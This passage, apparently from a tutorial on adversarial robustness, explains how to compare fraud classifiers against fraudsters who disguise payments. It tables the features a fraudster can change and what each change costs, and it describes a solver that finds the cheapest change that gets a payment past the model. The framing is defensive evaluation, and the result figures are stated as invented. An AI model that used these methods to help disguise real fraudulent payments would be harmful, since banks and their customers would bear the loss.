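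Both can also show how close a prediction is to changing. A payment of 460 from a 12-day-old account is 60 above the payment threshold and 18 days below the account-age threshold. For 1-NN, the list of neighbours has to include the nearest training point of another class, even if it would not normally be shown, because the half-gap certificate uses the distance to that point.

A model can be easy to read and still have a small margin. Hsu and colleagues proved that short rule lists, which are among the most readable models, may fail after one or a few changes to each input. An attacker can also read the rules to see what to change.

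Inspection is more useful for sorting the weaknesses that an attack has found. Chandra and colleagues sorted the 258 test inputs near which their boosted model changed its prediction. For 35 of them, nearby training points had different labels, so a change in prediction was expected. Another 86 had too few training points nearby to tell whether the change was expected. A reviewer could start with the other 137, where the nearby training points all had the same label, which suggests a fault in the model.

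A list of neighbours reveals other people's records, so a bank might show it to its fraud team but not to a customer. A small tree reveals much less. Hsu and colleagues prove that a tree with L leaves, fitted to data with d yes-or-no features, contains an amount of information about that data that is at most of order L log d. Releasing many different trees fitted to the same data makes the data easier to reconstruct.

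### A fraud model with 30 features

Suppose a bank has 80,000 labelled payments from the past year, 1,600 of them fraudulent, and wants to block fraud as it happens. Each payment has 30 features. A fraudster controls six of them and will spend at most 100 to disguise a payment.

| Feature | Possible change | Cost to the fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Down by up to 100 | The amount given up |
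| Hour of the day | Any hour | None |
| Type of shop | Any type | 10 |
| Type of device | Any type | 20 |
| Payments in the past day | Up by as many as 3 | 5 each |
| Average payment in the past day | Must match the payments made | None of its own |

The other 24 features, such as the age of the account and past complaints, are outside the fraudster's control.

The bank should fit three models on the first nine months of data, choose their settings on the tenth month and test them on the last two. It should set each model's threshold so that all three block the same share of legitimate payments, say 1%.

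- Boosted trees that use only the 24 fixed features. No change to the other six can affect them, so their accuracy under this attack equals their ordinary accuracy, and no solver is needed. Any other model has to improve on this one to be worth the extra work.
- A GROOT forest on all 30 features, with a separate limit for each feature and only fraudulent payments allowed to move. A feature that can change freely gets its full range as the limit, which discourages the forest from relying on it.
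- A pretrained network on all 30 features, as a standard for accuracy. With fewer than 100,000 rows, it is likely to be the most accurate of the three.

The mixed-integer program can find the lowest-cost change that would get each fraudulent payment past the forest. It should include the costs, allow only one shop type at a time, and keep the average consistent with the payments made. The forest has to be small enough for the solver to finish. Gerlach and colleagues found that, on larger data sets, the perturbation needed to fool a forest depended much more on the depth of its trees than on their number. Early tests can therefore use a tenth of the trees at full depth, but the final forest still needs its own check. Using a tenth of the trees made the search between 10 and over 1,000 times faster.

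The bank should test the network with both a label-only search and a gradient attack, under the same rules. It should also test the network on the adversarial examples that the forest misclassified.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Model | Fraud caught, no disguise | Fraud caught, best disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Trees on 24 fixed features | 70% | 70%, exact |
| GROOT forest | 82% | 74%, exact |
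| Pretrained network | 88% | at most 35% |

If a share a of fraudsters disguise their payments as well as they can, the network catches 88(1 − a) + 35a per cent of fraud and the forest catches 82(1 − a) + 74a per cent. These rates are equal when a = 6/45, or about 13%. The network's 35% is an upper bound, so the true break-even point is at most about 13%. The bank should choose the forest if it expects more than this share of fraudsters to adapt.

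The choice between the forest and the fixed-feature trees is closer. The two test months contain only about 270 frauds, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly five points. The forest's four-point advantage under attack could be chance, but its 12-point advantage on undisguised fraud probably isn't. If the bank expects nearly every fraudster to adapt, the fixed-feature trees may be good enough, and they are much easier to maintain.

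The bank's report should give the dates of the split, the share of legitimate payments blocked, and the table of permitted changes and their costs. It should show how much fraud each model catches with budgets of 50, 100 and 200, because the budget of 100 is a guess. It should also list the attacks on the network, the number of queries each used, and the share of payments the solver settled in time. Payments it could not settle should count as missed, so that the forest's figure remains a guarantee for the payments tested.
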